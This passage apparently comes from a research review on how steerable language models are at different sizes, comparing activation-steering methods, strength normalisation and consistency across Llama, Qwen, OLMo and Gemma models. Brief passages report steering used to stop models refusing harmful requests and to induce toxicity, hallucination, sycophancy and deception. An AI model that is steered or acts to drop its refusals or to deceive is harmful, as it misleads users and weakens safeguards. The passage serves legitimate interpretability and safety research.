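The two Llama 3.1 models belong to the same generation, so comparing them is the better test of size. The 70B model was 5 points ahead of the 8B model with hard labels but 22 points behind with soft labels, where the 8B model did better in all five classes. Comparing the two 70B models tests the effect of generation. Llama 3.3 was 8 points behind Llama 3.1 with hard labels and 10 points ahead with soft ones. Neither set of labels therefore shows an advantage for both "newer" and "larger" models.

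The soft-label experiments also used more strengths, ten instead of six in the 8B model, which gives more chances to succeed on each question. The extra strengths do not seem to explain the 8B model's gain, because the hard-label average stayed at about 78% when Davarmanesh and colleagues tried all ten there too.

The 70B models may have needed more prompts. Their residual stream is twice as wide as the 8B model's, so 400 prompts give a less precise estimate of a direction. Tripling the number of prompts raised the soft-label average from 72.5% to 84.3% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 83.0% to 85.9% in Llama 3.3 70B. Both stayed below the 94.8% that the 8B model reached with 400 prompts. The comparison is inexact because the researchers also rescaled the activations in the experiment with more prompts. Still, using the same number of prompts for every model may put larger models at a disadvantage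 unrelated to how they respond to a good vector.

There is other evidence against the claim about newer models. *Do No Harm*, a blog post on moral dilemmas, describes steering Llama models with SAE features for concepts such as fairness and empathy. The newer Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1, and it was also more confident in its answers. However, that experiment used different vectors and a narrower set of questions.

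### A 7B model that outscored a 32B model

Companies train classifiers to detect bad answers from language models, but well-behaved models produce few bad answers to train on. Deshpande and colleagues wanted to see if steering could produce more. They steered OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 32B towards four faults: unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support), toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy.

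For each fault, they extracted vectors from 128 pairs of examples by four methods: CAA, CAA with the vector rescaled to length 1, the Recursive Feature Machine, and logistic regression, a linear classifier whose weights serve as the vector. In each of the resulting 16 configurations, both models answered 100 prompts at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, with 256 tokens per answer.

The score has three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer showed the fault. ArmoRM, a model trained to rate text, scored coherence. A measure of vocabulary called MTLD scored diversity, roughly by how far a text can run before it repeats too many words. The researchers rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and took the harmonic mean:

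H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

Here S is success, C is coherence and D is diversity. The harmonic mean falls sharply when any of the three scores is low. An answer that scores 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.3 for diversity has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. If any score is zero, the combined score is zero.

When Deshpande and colleagues trained classifiers on text from the 7B model, higher steering success was associated with worse detection of sycophancy and unfaithfulness. Text that shows a fault very strongly can be so repetitive or incoherent that a classifier learns little from it about real answers.

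The 7B model scored significantly higher in 8 of the 16 configurations, the 32B model in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 16 tests, so sampling noise is a poor explanation for ten. Deshpande and colleagues also report a negative correlation between size and score in 14 of the 16 configurations, but with only two sizes, a negative correlation just means that the smaller model had the higher average.

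The 16 configurations are also not 16 independent tests of the effect of size, because they all use the same two models, and two of the four methods produce vectors that differ only in length. About 1,000 answers per model and configuration are enough to detect even a small difference between these two checkpoints, but not to show that size causes it, since any other difference between the models would be present in all 16 comparisons. Deshpande and colleagues accept this limit and confine their conclusion to OLMo.

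### What could explain the conflict

Beaglehole and colleagues did not penalize lost coherence or diversity, but this difference does not explain the opposite results. The 7B OLMo model had the higher average even on success alone, though the penalties may widen its lead.

The choice of steering strength may better explain the opposite results. The 512-concept test used each model's best result from a range of strengths chosen for that model, while the OLMo comparison used the same ten strengths for both models. Suppose a small model's success rates at five strengths are 20%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 20%, and a large model's are 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The small model has the higher average, 40% to 30%, but the large model has the higher best result, 70% to 60%. The stretched strength curve that Hao and colleagues found in Llama 3 could produce this pattern.

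One detail in the OLMo results fits this explanation. When Deshpande and colleagues steered towards hallucination with the Recursive Feature Machine, strength correlated more weakly with both coherence (−0.12 against −0.33) and success (0.07 against 0.14) in the 32B model than in the 7B model. The same range of strengths may have disturbed the 32B model less in every respect, as a smaller relative push would, but these correlations do not measure the size of the push.

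The models may also have different baselines, since a larger model plausibly hallucinates less before steering. Haiku rated how faulty each answer was, not how much steering had changed it. If steering raised the 7B model from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale and the 32B model from 1.5 to 2.5, both would have moved by one point, but the 7B model would score higher. Baselines matter less for the 512 concepts, because an unsteered model of any size will rarely bring up one of them, such as a fear of buttons.

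The two kinds of concept also differ in how assistants are trained to treat them. An assistant will readily play a medievalist or a boastful character when asked, but developers train assistants not to be toxic or make things up. That training may have worked better on the larger OLMo model. If so, both results could be right, because larger models could be easier to steer into roles and harder to steer into toxicity or fabrication. Neither study tested both kinds of concept, so this remains a guess.

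Deshpande and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, recording at a different token moved the Recursive Feature Machine's average from 26.6% to 61.3%, a bigger difference than between any two Llama models' averages in the table. If the last token suited the 7B OLMo model better than the 32B one, that alone could have produced the gap.

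Differences in answer length and judging seem less likely to be the main reason for the opposite results. A 256-token answer has far more room than a 20-word one to drift off the concept or become repetitive, and a larger model might do so more or less often. The yes-or-no judge can pass an answer that only mentions the concept, while a five-point scale distinguishes a mention from a strong display. Deshpande and colleagues found that Haiku's ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of Opus, a larger Claude model, but agreement between two models from one company does not show that either agrees with people.

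On this evidence, the most plausible causes of the opposite results are steering strength, the models' unsteered scores and the choice of token. A direct test would steer each OLMo model over its own range of strengths, subtract its unsteered score, and try several tokens. Until someone does this, the OLMo result is weak evidence that larger models are harder to steer, and the ranking in Llama depends too much on the extraction method to show that they are easier to steer.

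### Steering against prompting

Steering might improve with model size and still fall further behind prompting, which means asking the model for the behaviour, because larger models also tend to follow instructions better. AxBench, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares the two on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting was better than every other method at producing the requested behaviour, and fine-tuning, which retrains the model on examples, came second. This ranking doesn't show whether steering was further behind at 9B than at 2B.

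The blog post *Mind the Coherence Gap* covers a wider range of model sizes. It tests Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny" and picks SAE features to change, using ten such requests with 30 prompts each. Prompting was about the best method overall. Auto Steer on its own lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the target behaviour than prompting did. The post reports consistent patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so steering did not catch up with prompting in a model almost nine times as large. However, the two models are from different generations, and GPT-4o mini was the only judge.

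Better tuning narrowed the gap in an 8B model but did not close it. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B dwell on the Eiffel Tower, imitating Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Clamping a well-chosen feature made the model mention the tower more often without harming fluency, but a direct instruction in the system prompt still worked better. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once worked only marginally better than steering one. This fits the cleaner-directions prediction, but the experiment would have to be repeated in a larger model to show whether size matters.

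Prompting has less of an advantage when a model does not follow instructions. Davarmanesh and colleagues used steering to stop models from refusing harmful requests, which plain instructions often fail to do. In the classifier experiment, text from the best steering configurations was more useful than text from prompts for three of the four faults. But steering every layer beat prompting in only 29 of 112 runs, and all of them used text from the 7B model.

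Prompting therefore usually beats steering in models from 2B to 70B parameters when the model complies with the request. The gap doesn't close as models get larger in any of these results, and there are too few results to tell whether it grows.

### Models above 100 billion parameters

Few steering experiments use larger models, and those that do address other questions. Anthropic demonstrated its Golden Gate Bridge feature only in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size it has not published. The demonstration shows that steering can work in a commercial model, but it included no smaller model for comparison. Beaglehole and colleagues tested open models but not closed ones such as Claude, according to UC San Diego.

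Among models of known size, the clearest case is Llama 3.1 405B. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Anthropic had reported some success with Claude Opus. Llama failed in all 400 trials, and trying four layers and many strengths did not help. The post tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's post-training, possibly combined with size, but Anthropic has not disclosed Opus's size.

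A model could also fail to report an added concept and still write about it at length, so the result of 0 out of 400 is weak evidence about how steerable the 405B model is. Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's demonstration compares steerability across sizes. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a commentary on models that resist steering, calls for better experiments on models larger than Llama 3.3 70B.

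## An audit of 17 models that corrects for unequal steering doses

Unequal steering strengths could explain much of the disagreement so far. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tried to remove this problem by setting each push as a fraction of the residual stream's length. (Yuqi Wu's group is not the one behind AxBench.) They steered 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, steerability at first seemed to grow with model size, but no significant trend remained after they corrected the strength and chose the layer more carefully. This is a good reason not to compare models at raw strengths, though it is only weak evidence that size makes no difference.

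### What the audit measured

The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. The 24 concepts form 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice, and cover cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. For each concept, Wu and colleagues averaged the model's activations on a few sentences about it and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. Some of the sentences about a concept name it, while others only describe it, for example by referring to Paris as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands".

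They then gave the steered model six neutral prompts and compared the log-probabilities of two sets of words. For Paris, the target words are Paris, France, Eiffel and French, and the control words belong to Tokyo. The effect of steering is the change in

log p(target) − log p(control)

Suppose the two log-probabilities are −8 and −7 without steering, a difference of −1. If steering changes them to −3 and −9, the difference becomes +6 and the effect is +7. With natural logarithms, the target words have become about 1,100 times as likely relative to the control words.

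The control words are meant to keep the score from rising when steering makes every city name more likely. But the score can rise even when the target words become less likely, if the control words fall by more. If steering changed the two values to −12 and −20, the effect would be +9, even though the model would be less likely to write "Paris" than before.

Wu and colleagues also checked that steering towards the control concept reversed the effect and that random directions did not produce it. A concept passed if it met all these conditions.

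### Why one multiplier gives unequal pushes

In the Qwen3 models, the raw difference vector d was between 12% and 27% as long as the stream h, with no consistent relation to model size. A multiplier of 1 therefore moves one model's stream by 12% of its length and another's by 27%.

To move both streams by 25%, a researcher needs a multiplier of 0.25/0.12, or about 2.1, in the first model and 0.25/0.27, or about 0.9, in the second. Using 2.1 in both would move the second stream by 57%.

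Wu and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, d̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and c is the relative strength. At c = 0.25, the added vector has length 25 if the stream has length 100, and length 10 if the stream has length 40. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same formula, with ‖h‖ measured separately for each token, because a fixed absolute strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

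### Why stronger steering stops helping

Wu and colleagues tried relative strengths up to 8, where the added vector is eight times as long as the stream itself. The effect rose to a peak at a low or intermediate strength, then fell. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so the same relative strength can still be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

The simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed does not explain the fall. In that model, the contrast between a target token T and a control token C is

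log p(T) − log p(C) = (w_T − w_C)·h + α(w_T − w_C)·v

where w_T and w_C are the output weights for the two tokens. This is a straight line in α. Either token can lose probability to a third one, but that loss affects both log-probabilities equally and cancels in the difference. The inverted U must therefore come from parts of a real transformer that the simplified model leaves out, which are the rescaling of the stream and the reaction of later layers to the push.

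The steering strengths in the audit were also high for generating text. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards Paris as it wrote a short everyday story. At c = 0.2, the text stayed fluent, and the character looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model repeated "Parisian" over and over.

Yet the lowest strength in the main comparison was 0.25, or 0.5 for models above 14B. The fluent range varies between concepts, so this one example does not prove that the other steered models would have written nonsense. But the audit measures how far steering can shift a preference between words, and some of those shifts probably occur at strengths that would ruin an answer.

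### Choosing the layer and strength on other concepts

Wu and colleagues split the 24 concepts into four groups to keep lucky choices of layer and strength from inflating the results. They used three groups to find the best of 15 combinations of layer (40%, 60% or 80% of the model's depth) and strength (five values from 0.25 to 4), then scored the fourth group with that combination. They repeated this until they had scored every group.

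The audit also shows how large the bias from such choices can be. Wu and colleagues searched one model for the individual neurons that best distinguished a concept from other text. These neurons separated the two by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used for the search, but by only about 2 on new examples.

Selection sometimes inflates results less than this. Raj chose layers and strengths for CAA on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second.

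In Qwen3, the share of concepts that passed depended greatly on the operating point. With operating points chosen on other concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, in order from the 0.6B model to the 14B model. With a hand-picked layer two-thirds of the way through the model and a relative strength of 1, they were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, which could look like a collapse in larger models.

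The procedure selected the layer at 80% of the depth for all of these models. That was the deepest layer it could select, so the best layer may be even later. It is also much later than in most CAA experiments. Raj's best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and 63% to 70% through Qwen2.5 7B. One plausible reason is that Wu and colleagues scored particular words, and late layers are close to where the model produces its next word.

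The audit added the steering vector so late that only a fifth of the layers remained after it, in large and small models alike. That makes the audit a poor test of whether later layers weaken the vector's effect. Ali and colleagues steered Llama 2 about 40% of the way through, so the audit's result for Qwen3 could be correct without contradicting the decline they found.

### How the trend appeared and disappeared

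The uncorrected method used a raw vector, a raw multiplier, a fixed layer and the probability of the concept's first token. With these choices, the gain rose steadily from the 0.6B model to the 14B model. Wu and colleagues point out that this rise looked just like an emergent capability, one that appears as models grow.

When the audit used relative strengths, held-out operating points and the target-control score, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The range from 0.6B to 14B spans about 4.5 doublings, so the fitted rise across it is 1.4, compared with an average effect of about 12.

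Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices (the units of strength, the operating point or the score) removes the trend, but their breakdown supports a narrower claim. It combined raw or relative strengths with fixed or held-out operating points, but used the target-control score in all four cases, so it cannot show how relative strengths would affect the original trend in first-token probability. With raw strengths and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62 that only just includes zero.

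The average effects in all 17 models show how little the fitted slope can tell us:

| Family | Models up to 14B, finer search | Models from 24B, coarser search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: +9.4; 1.7B: +17.2; 4B: +6.9; 8B: +13.2; 14B: +13.1 | 32B: +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 72B: +7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: +11.0; 3B: +13.1; 8B: +11.0 | 70B: +4.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: +21.0 | 27B: +22.9 |
| Mistral | 8B: +7.0 | 24B: +5.5 |
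| Phi | 3.8B: +29.4; 14B: +17.8 | none |

Between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, the effect falls by 10.3, about seven times the fitted rise from 0.6B to 14B. Wu and colleagues calculated the published interval by resampling concepts, not models, so it leaves out this scatter. An ordinary regression through the five Qwen3 averages gives almost the same slope, but its 95% interval is about −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling, wide enough for steerability to double or disappear between 0.6B and 14B.

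For relative strengths and held-out operating points, the breakdown gives the same slope, +0.31, but with a wider interval, from −2.87 to +4.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. But halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide.

Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models. More concepts would narrow the published interval, but only more models would show whether the scatter between sizes hides a trend. Wu and colleagues list their Qwen3 models as base checkpoints, taken before post-training, which removes post-training as a source of difference between sizes. Each size is still a separate training run, so other differences in training could hide an effect of size or be mistaken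 for one.

### Results from 24B to 72B

Steering had a significantly positive effect in all five of the largest models. The 95% intervals were +4.5 to +6.4 for Mistral Small 24B, +18.5 to +27.1 for Gemma 2 27B, +2.7 to +7.2 for Qwen3-32B, +3.0 to +6.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and +6.0 to +8.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Steering therefore still has some effect at these sizes, at least on preferences between words.

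Qwen3-32B scored below all five smaller Qwen3 models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored less than half as much as any smaller Llama. Adding Qwen3-32B to the regression reverses the trend, changing the slope from +0.31 to about −0.70 per doubling.

Wu and colleagues leave out Qwen3-32B because they searched fewer operating points in the largest models, testing only two layers (at 67% and 80% of the depth) and three strengths (0.5, 1 and 2). This coarser search could have missed a better point, but it included the layer at 80%, which was best in every smaller Qwen3 model. If the 32B model follows the same pattern, the search must have missed the best strength, perhaps one near 0.25.

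A coarse search does not always give a low score. Gemma 2 27B had a coarser search than the 9B model but scored slightly higher.

The low value at 32B could reflect a real decline or just the coarser search. Wu and colleagues could test this without new experiments, because the finer search already includes the layer at 80% with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. They could rescore Qwen3-14B with only those three options. If its effect fell from +13.1 to about +5, the coarser search would be enough to explain the low value at 32B. If it stayed near +13, the low value would look more like a real decline.

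Another difference is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Qwen3-32B scored about the same at 8 and 16 bits (+4.9 and +4.3), so 8-bit storage is unlikely to explain its low value. Llama 3.1 70B was too large to run at 8 bits and ran at 4 bits instead, which this check does not cover.

Evidence from smaller models suggests that 4-bit storage is not the main cause either. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) extracted steering vectors from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors from the 4-bit copies pointed in almost the same direction as those from the 16-bit originals, with cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. But one of the four, Mistral 7B, lost 18 percentage points on school mathematics problems at 4 bits before any steering, so quantization can change a model substantially even when the steering direction barely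 changes.

### Strengths that do not transfer between models

Other experiments also show that a strength suited to one model can be useless in another. Bhandari and Wade steered their four models towards longer or shorter reasoning with vectors of length 1. Beyond a certain strength, the models stopped finishing their answers properly. The table shows the range of strengths below that point, and the largest usable strength divided by the length of the residual stream.

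| Model | Stream length | Usable strengths | Largest usable strength as a share of stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | 50% |

The largest usable strength differs 50-fold between Mistral and Gemma, although the models are of similar size. As a share of stream length, the limits differ less than sixfold, so using relative strength removes most of the mismatch. The limits are approximate because Bhandari and Wade tested strengths in steps. Qwen2.5, for example, worked at 40 and began to fail at 60.

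Steering with SAE features has the same problem. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered four small models towards medical, financial and legal text. The best strength was usually 5 in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, 30 in Gemma 2 2B and 500 in Gemma 3 1B. When steered towards financial text at a strength of 5, Gemma 3 1B wrote about driving to a funeral, but at a suitable strength it wrote about net profit.

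Joshi and colleagues set the steering strength by a rule instead of searching for it. They scaled it in proportion to the average size of each model's active SAE features, starting from 5 in GPT-2. That average was about 1.8 in GPT-2 and 280 in Gemma 3 1B, which gives Gemma a strength of roughly 5 × 280/1.8, or 780. The rule recovered 93% to 99% of the gain from a full search. Only the two Gemma models really test the scaling, since the rule left the strength at 5 in the other two. The gain measures only how closely the text matches the topic, and the steering made the text less fluent.

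These differences do not simply follow size. Gemma 3 1B needed a much higher strength than the larger Gemma 2 2B. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), a strength that steered an 8B Qwen3 model changed 13 of 1,624 answers in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, while a random direction changed 12. Scaling the strength to the typical distance between medical topics in each model's activations raised the number of changed answers to 118. The study recommends reporting this number so that readers can tell whether the steering was too weak or the model is hard to steer.

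Model families often need different steering strengths in other tasks too. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs, which took strengths of 5 to 25 in an 8B Llama model and 100 to 250 in a 7B Qwen model. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports similar effects on moral reasoning from a strength of 2 in Llama and 60 in Qwen. These strengths were the same fraction of each model's residual stream norm.

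Raw steering strengths may have contributed to the decline in Llama 2, but the audit included neither Llama 2 nor refusal, so it cannot show how much.

### What equal length leaves unequal

Two pushes can be the same fraction of the stream's length and still have very different effects, partly because they point in different directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed early activations in various directions while keeping the activations' length constant. Small pushes barely affected later layers. As the pushes grew, the response became up to about 70 times larger in the most sensitive direction than in the least sensitive one. If a concept's vector lies along a more sensitive direction in one model than in another, the same relative strength will have a larger effect in that model.

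The side effects of steering also varied with depth. Raj steered one behaviour at a time with a push of 20% of the stream's length and measured how much the other behaviours changed. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the models' depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

The length can also be misleading because a few entries of the residual stream can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose a stream has a length of 400 and a single entry of 390. The remaining entries have a combined length of √(400² − 390²), or about 89. A push of 10% of the stream's length is 40, which is 45% of the combined length of the remaining entries. In a model without such a large entry, a push of the same relative strength would be much gentler.

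Some of the inequality in steering doses may depend on model size. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on an unrelated prompt. The output barely changed at first, then jumped partway, then barely changed again. The jump was sharper in the larger models of both the OLMo family (1B and 7B) and the Qwen2 family (0.5B to 7B).

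If steering vectors behave the same way, a larger model could respond less than a small one to a weak push and more to a push strong enough to reach the jump. The evidence is indirect because Janiak and colleagues moved between real activations instead of adding concept vectors. They also worked mostly just after the first layer, and the jump was less sharp when they repeated the test at layer 7 of one model.

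A fairer comparison could match pushes by how much they change a model's predictions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, do this with KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They run neutral prompts with and without steering and adjust the strength until the average divergence is about 0.1. For a small push of strength c along v, the divergence κ is approximately

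κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small pushes in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in another. At c = 1, the divergence is 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. To bring the second down to 0.1, a researcher would have to halve the strength.

Matching models this way would show how much the intended behaviour changes for the same amount of disruption elsewhere, which is closer to what a user cares about than the length of a vector. The result would still depend on which neutral prompts were used. Luo and colleagues used the method to compare directions within a single model, not models of different sizes.

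## Whether larger models respond more consistently across inputs, behaviours and families

Even when researchers match the strength of steering fairly, it can backfire on some inputs without this showing in the average effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in others, from 2 to 70 billion parameters. Later studies cover more model families and tasks, and in one of them, on the choice of tools, larger models had a clear advantage.

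### The effect on each input

Tan and colleagues applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the answer that opposes the behaviour from the logit of the answer that matches it. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, fitted a straight line to the differences against steering strength, and used its slope as their measure of steerability.

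Suppose the difference in logits for one question is −2, 0.5 and 2.5 at steering strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 2.25, so steering works as intended. If the differences for another question are 1, 0.5 and −1, the slope is −1, and Tan and colleagues call that question anti-steerable.

The slopes varied widely within every behaviour. Behaviours that responded well on average usually had slopes in one cluster. Those that responded poorly, such as myopic reward, more often had two clusters, one of which sometimes lay below zero. The choice of layer does not seem to explain the poor responses, because a new search on the worst behaviours found the same best layer for almost all of them.

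The answer format explains part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters across the examples, but the models were still easier to steer when the answer matching the behaviour had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured letter was B for one behaviour and A for another. These effects accounted for much of the variation for some behaviours but little for others.

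### The same behaviours respond in different models

Tan and colleagues ranked behaviours by steerability in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and found a rank correlation of 0.77. Squaring this gives 0.59, so the two rankings share about 59% of their variation, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. They then added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B and found high correlations between all pairs of the four models. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not of the model.

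However, a rank correlation does not measure the overall level of steerability. If three behaviours had slopes of 3, 2 and 1 in a small model and 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in a large one, the correlation would be perfect, although the large model would be half as steerable. The result is therefore compatible with the decline that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2.

"Dataset" is also more accurate here than "behaviour". A language model wrote most of the questions, and all four models answered the same ones. Badly written questions would make a behaviour look hard to steer in any model, even if better questions about the same behaviour would not.

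Consistency carried over between models less well than average steerability did. The spread of slopes within a behaviour had a correlation of only 0.47 between Llama and Qwen, which accounts for about 22% of the variation in ranks. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the spread, or the share of anti-steerable inputs, falls as models get larger. The share would be a good measure for such a test because differences in how hard the models are pushed would distort it much less than they distort an average effect. If the same multipliers pushed one model twice as hard, its slopes would roughly double but keep their signs.

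In one comparison, steering was more consistent in the smaller model. Tan and colleagues tested whether steering still worked when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The correlation between steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 in the 7B Llama model and 0.69 in the 14B Qwen model, and steering lost more of its average effect in Qwen. Because the comparison includes only one model from each family, the difference could be due to either size or family.

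### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun looked for signs of unreliability in the activations. One sign is low cosine similarity between the paired differences and the steering vector. Suppose, as before, that two pairs give differences of (2, −1) and (2, 3), so the steering vector is (2, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.60 and 0.87, with an average of 0.73. If both differences pointed the same way, the average would be 1.

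The other sign is how much the two groups of examples overlap along the steering direction. The discriminability index, a standard measure of this, divides the gap between the groups' averages by their typical spread. If the averages are 10 and 4, a spread of 2 gives an index of 3 and very little overlap, while a spread of 12 gives an index of 0.5 and a lot of overlap. Behaviours whose examples overlapped less responded more reliably to steering.

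Braun concluded that steering becomes unreliable where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This suggests an easy test of the prediction that larger models have cleaner directions. If the prediction is right, agreement and separation should rise with size within a family of models, and researchers can calculate both without steering anything. Braun worked only with Llama 2 7B Chat, so the thesis does not test this.

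Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Several directions may support one behaviour, which would fit the redundancy prediction, or the vectors may share one component that produces most of their effect.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a larger set of 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate its free-text answers from 0 to 100. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (r = −0.05). This may not contradict Braun, since the gap alone ignores how spread out the examples are. The paper also describes the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in ratings, so it is unclear which one the correlation used.

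In one 8B model, the average rating after steering varied by 40 points across types of behaviour: 91 for personality traits, 71 for misaligned behaviours such as deception, 67 for stock characters such as pirates and 51 for public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a person. Public figures also came last when they varied the steering strength. The order of the other categories is less certain, because stock characters then reached higher peaks than personality traits.

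### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

Steering can also make a model perform a task. Given a few examples such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a language model will usually continue with antonyms, and researchers have tried to replace the examples with a vector. For a task vector, they copy the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples and paste it over the stream of a prompt without them. For a function vector, they find the attention heads that matter most for the task, average each head's output over many prompts, and add the sum of these averages to the stream.

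Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested these methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with a vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples. The shares below are of model-task combinations, not of models:

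| Method | Reached half of the five-example accuracy | Reached 90% | Reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The second row probably counts some lucky results as successes. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight settings for the number of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which makes more than 2,000 combinations in a model with 32 layers. They then kept the best score for each task, measured on only 50 test items.

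Researchers found almost no pattern in which models responded to function vectors. The results for task vectors come closer to a size trend, since task vectors worked "decently" in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. But the task-vector tests left out the Gemma 2 family, whose 27B model did especially poorly with function vectors, so results across a full set of large models might have been less consistent.

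The number of heads needed for a task also differed between models of similar size. For capital cities, GPT-J 6B came close to its best accuracy with a function vector built from two heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it was built from 128 heads, and accuracy kept improving up to 512. Factors other than size can therefore greatly affect how widely a model spreads a task over its parts, which is central to the redundancy prediction.

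Da Silva and colleagues give a cleaner comparison within families for a third method, DoLa. It adds no vector. Instead, it compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. The aim is more factual answers. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the changes in accuracy were:

| Family | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
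| Llama 2 (7B, 70B) | 0 points | −3 points |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0 points | 0 points |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | −2 points | −5 points |

Of the ten models tested with DoLa, two improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. The two that improved, Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B, were both small. DoLa is too different from CAA for these results to show how steering vectors scale, but they don't support the idea that larger models respond more dependably to interventions in general.

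### Steering the choice of tool

The best evidence that larger models respond more consistently comes from models that call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model called. (This is Zekun Wu's group, which did not carry out the 17-model audit.) They averaged the last layer's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. To switch a call from tool a to tool b, they subtracted a's average from b's and added the difference, scaled by the steering strength, just before the model wrote the tool's name.

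The main test used all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools at a strength of 0.7, and a trial counted as a success only if the model wrote the target tool's full name. The last two columns of the table come from a separate, evidently easier test on 20 pairs.

| Model | Switched, all pairs | Switched, if the unsteered call was right | Easier test, strength 0.7 | Easier test, strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
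| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 32% | 45% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45% | 48% | 50% | 90% |
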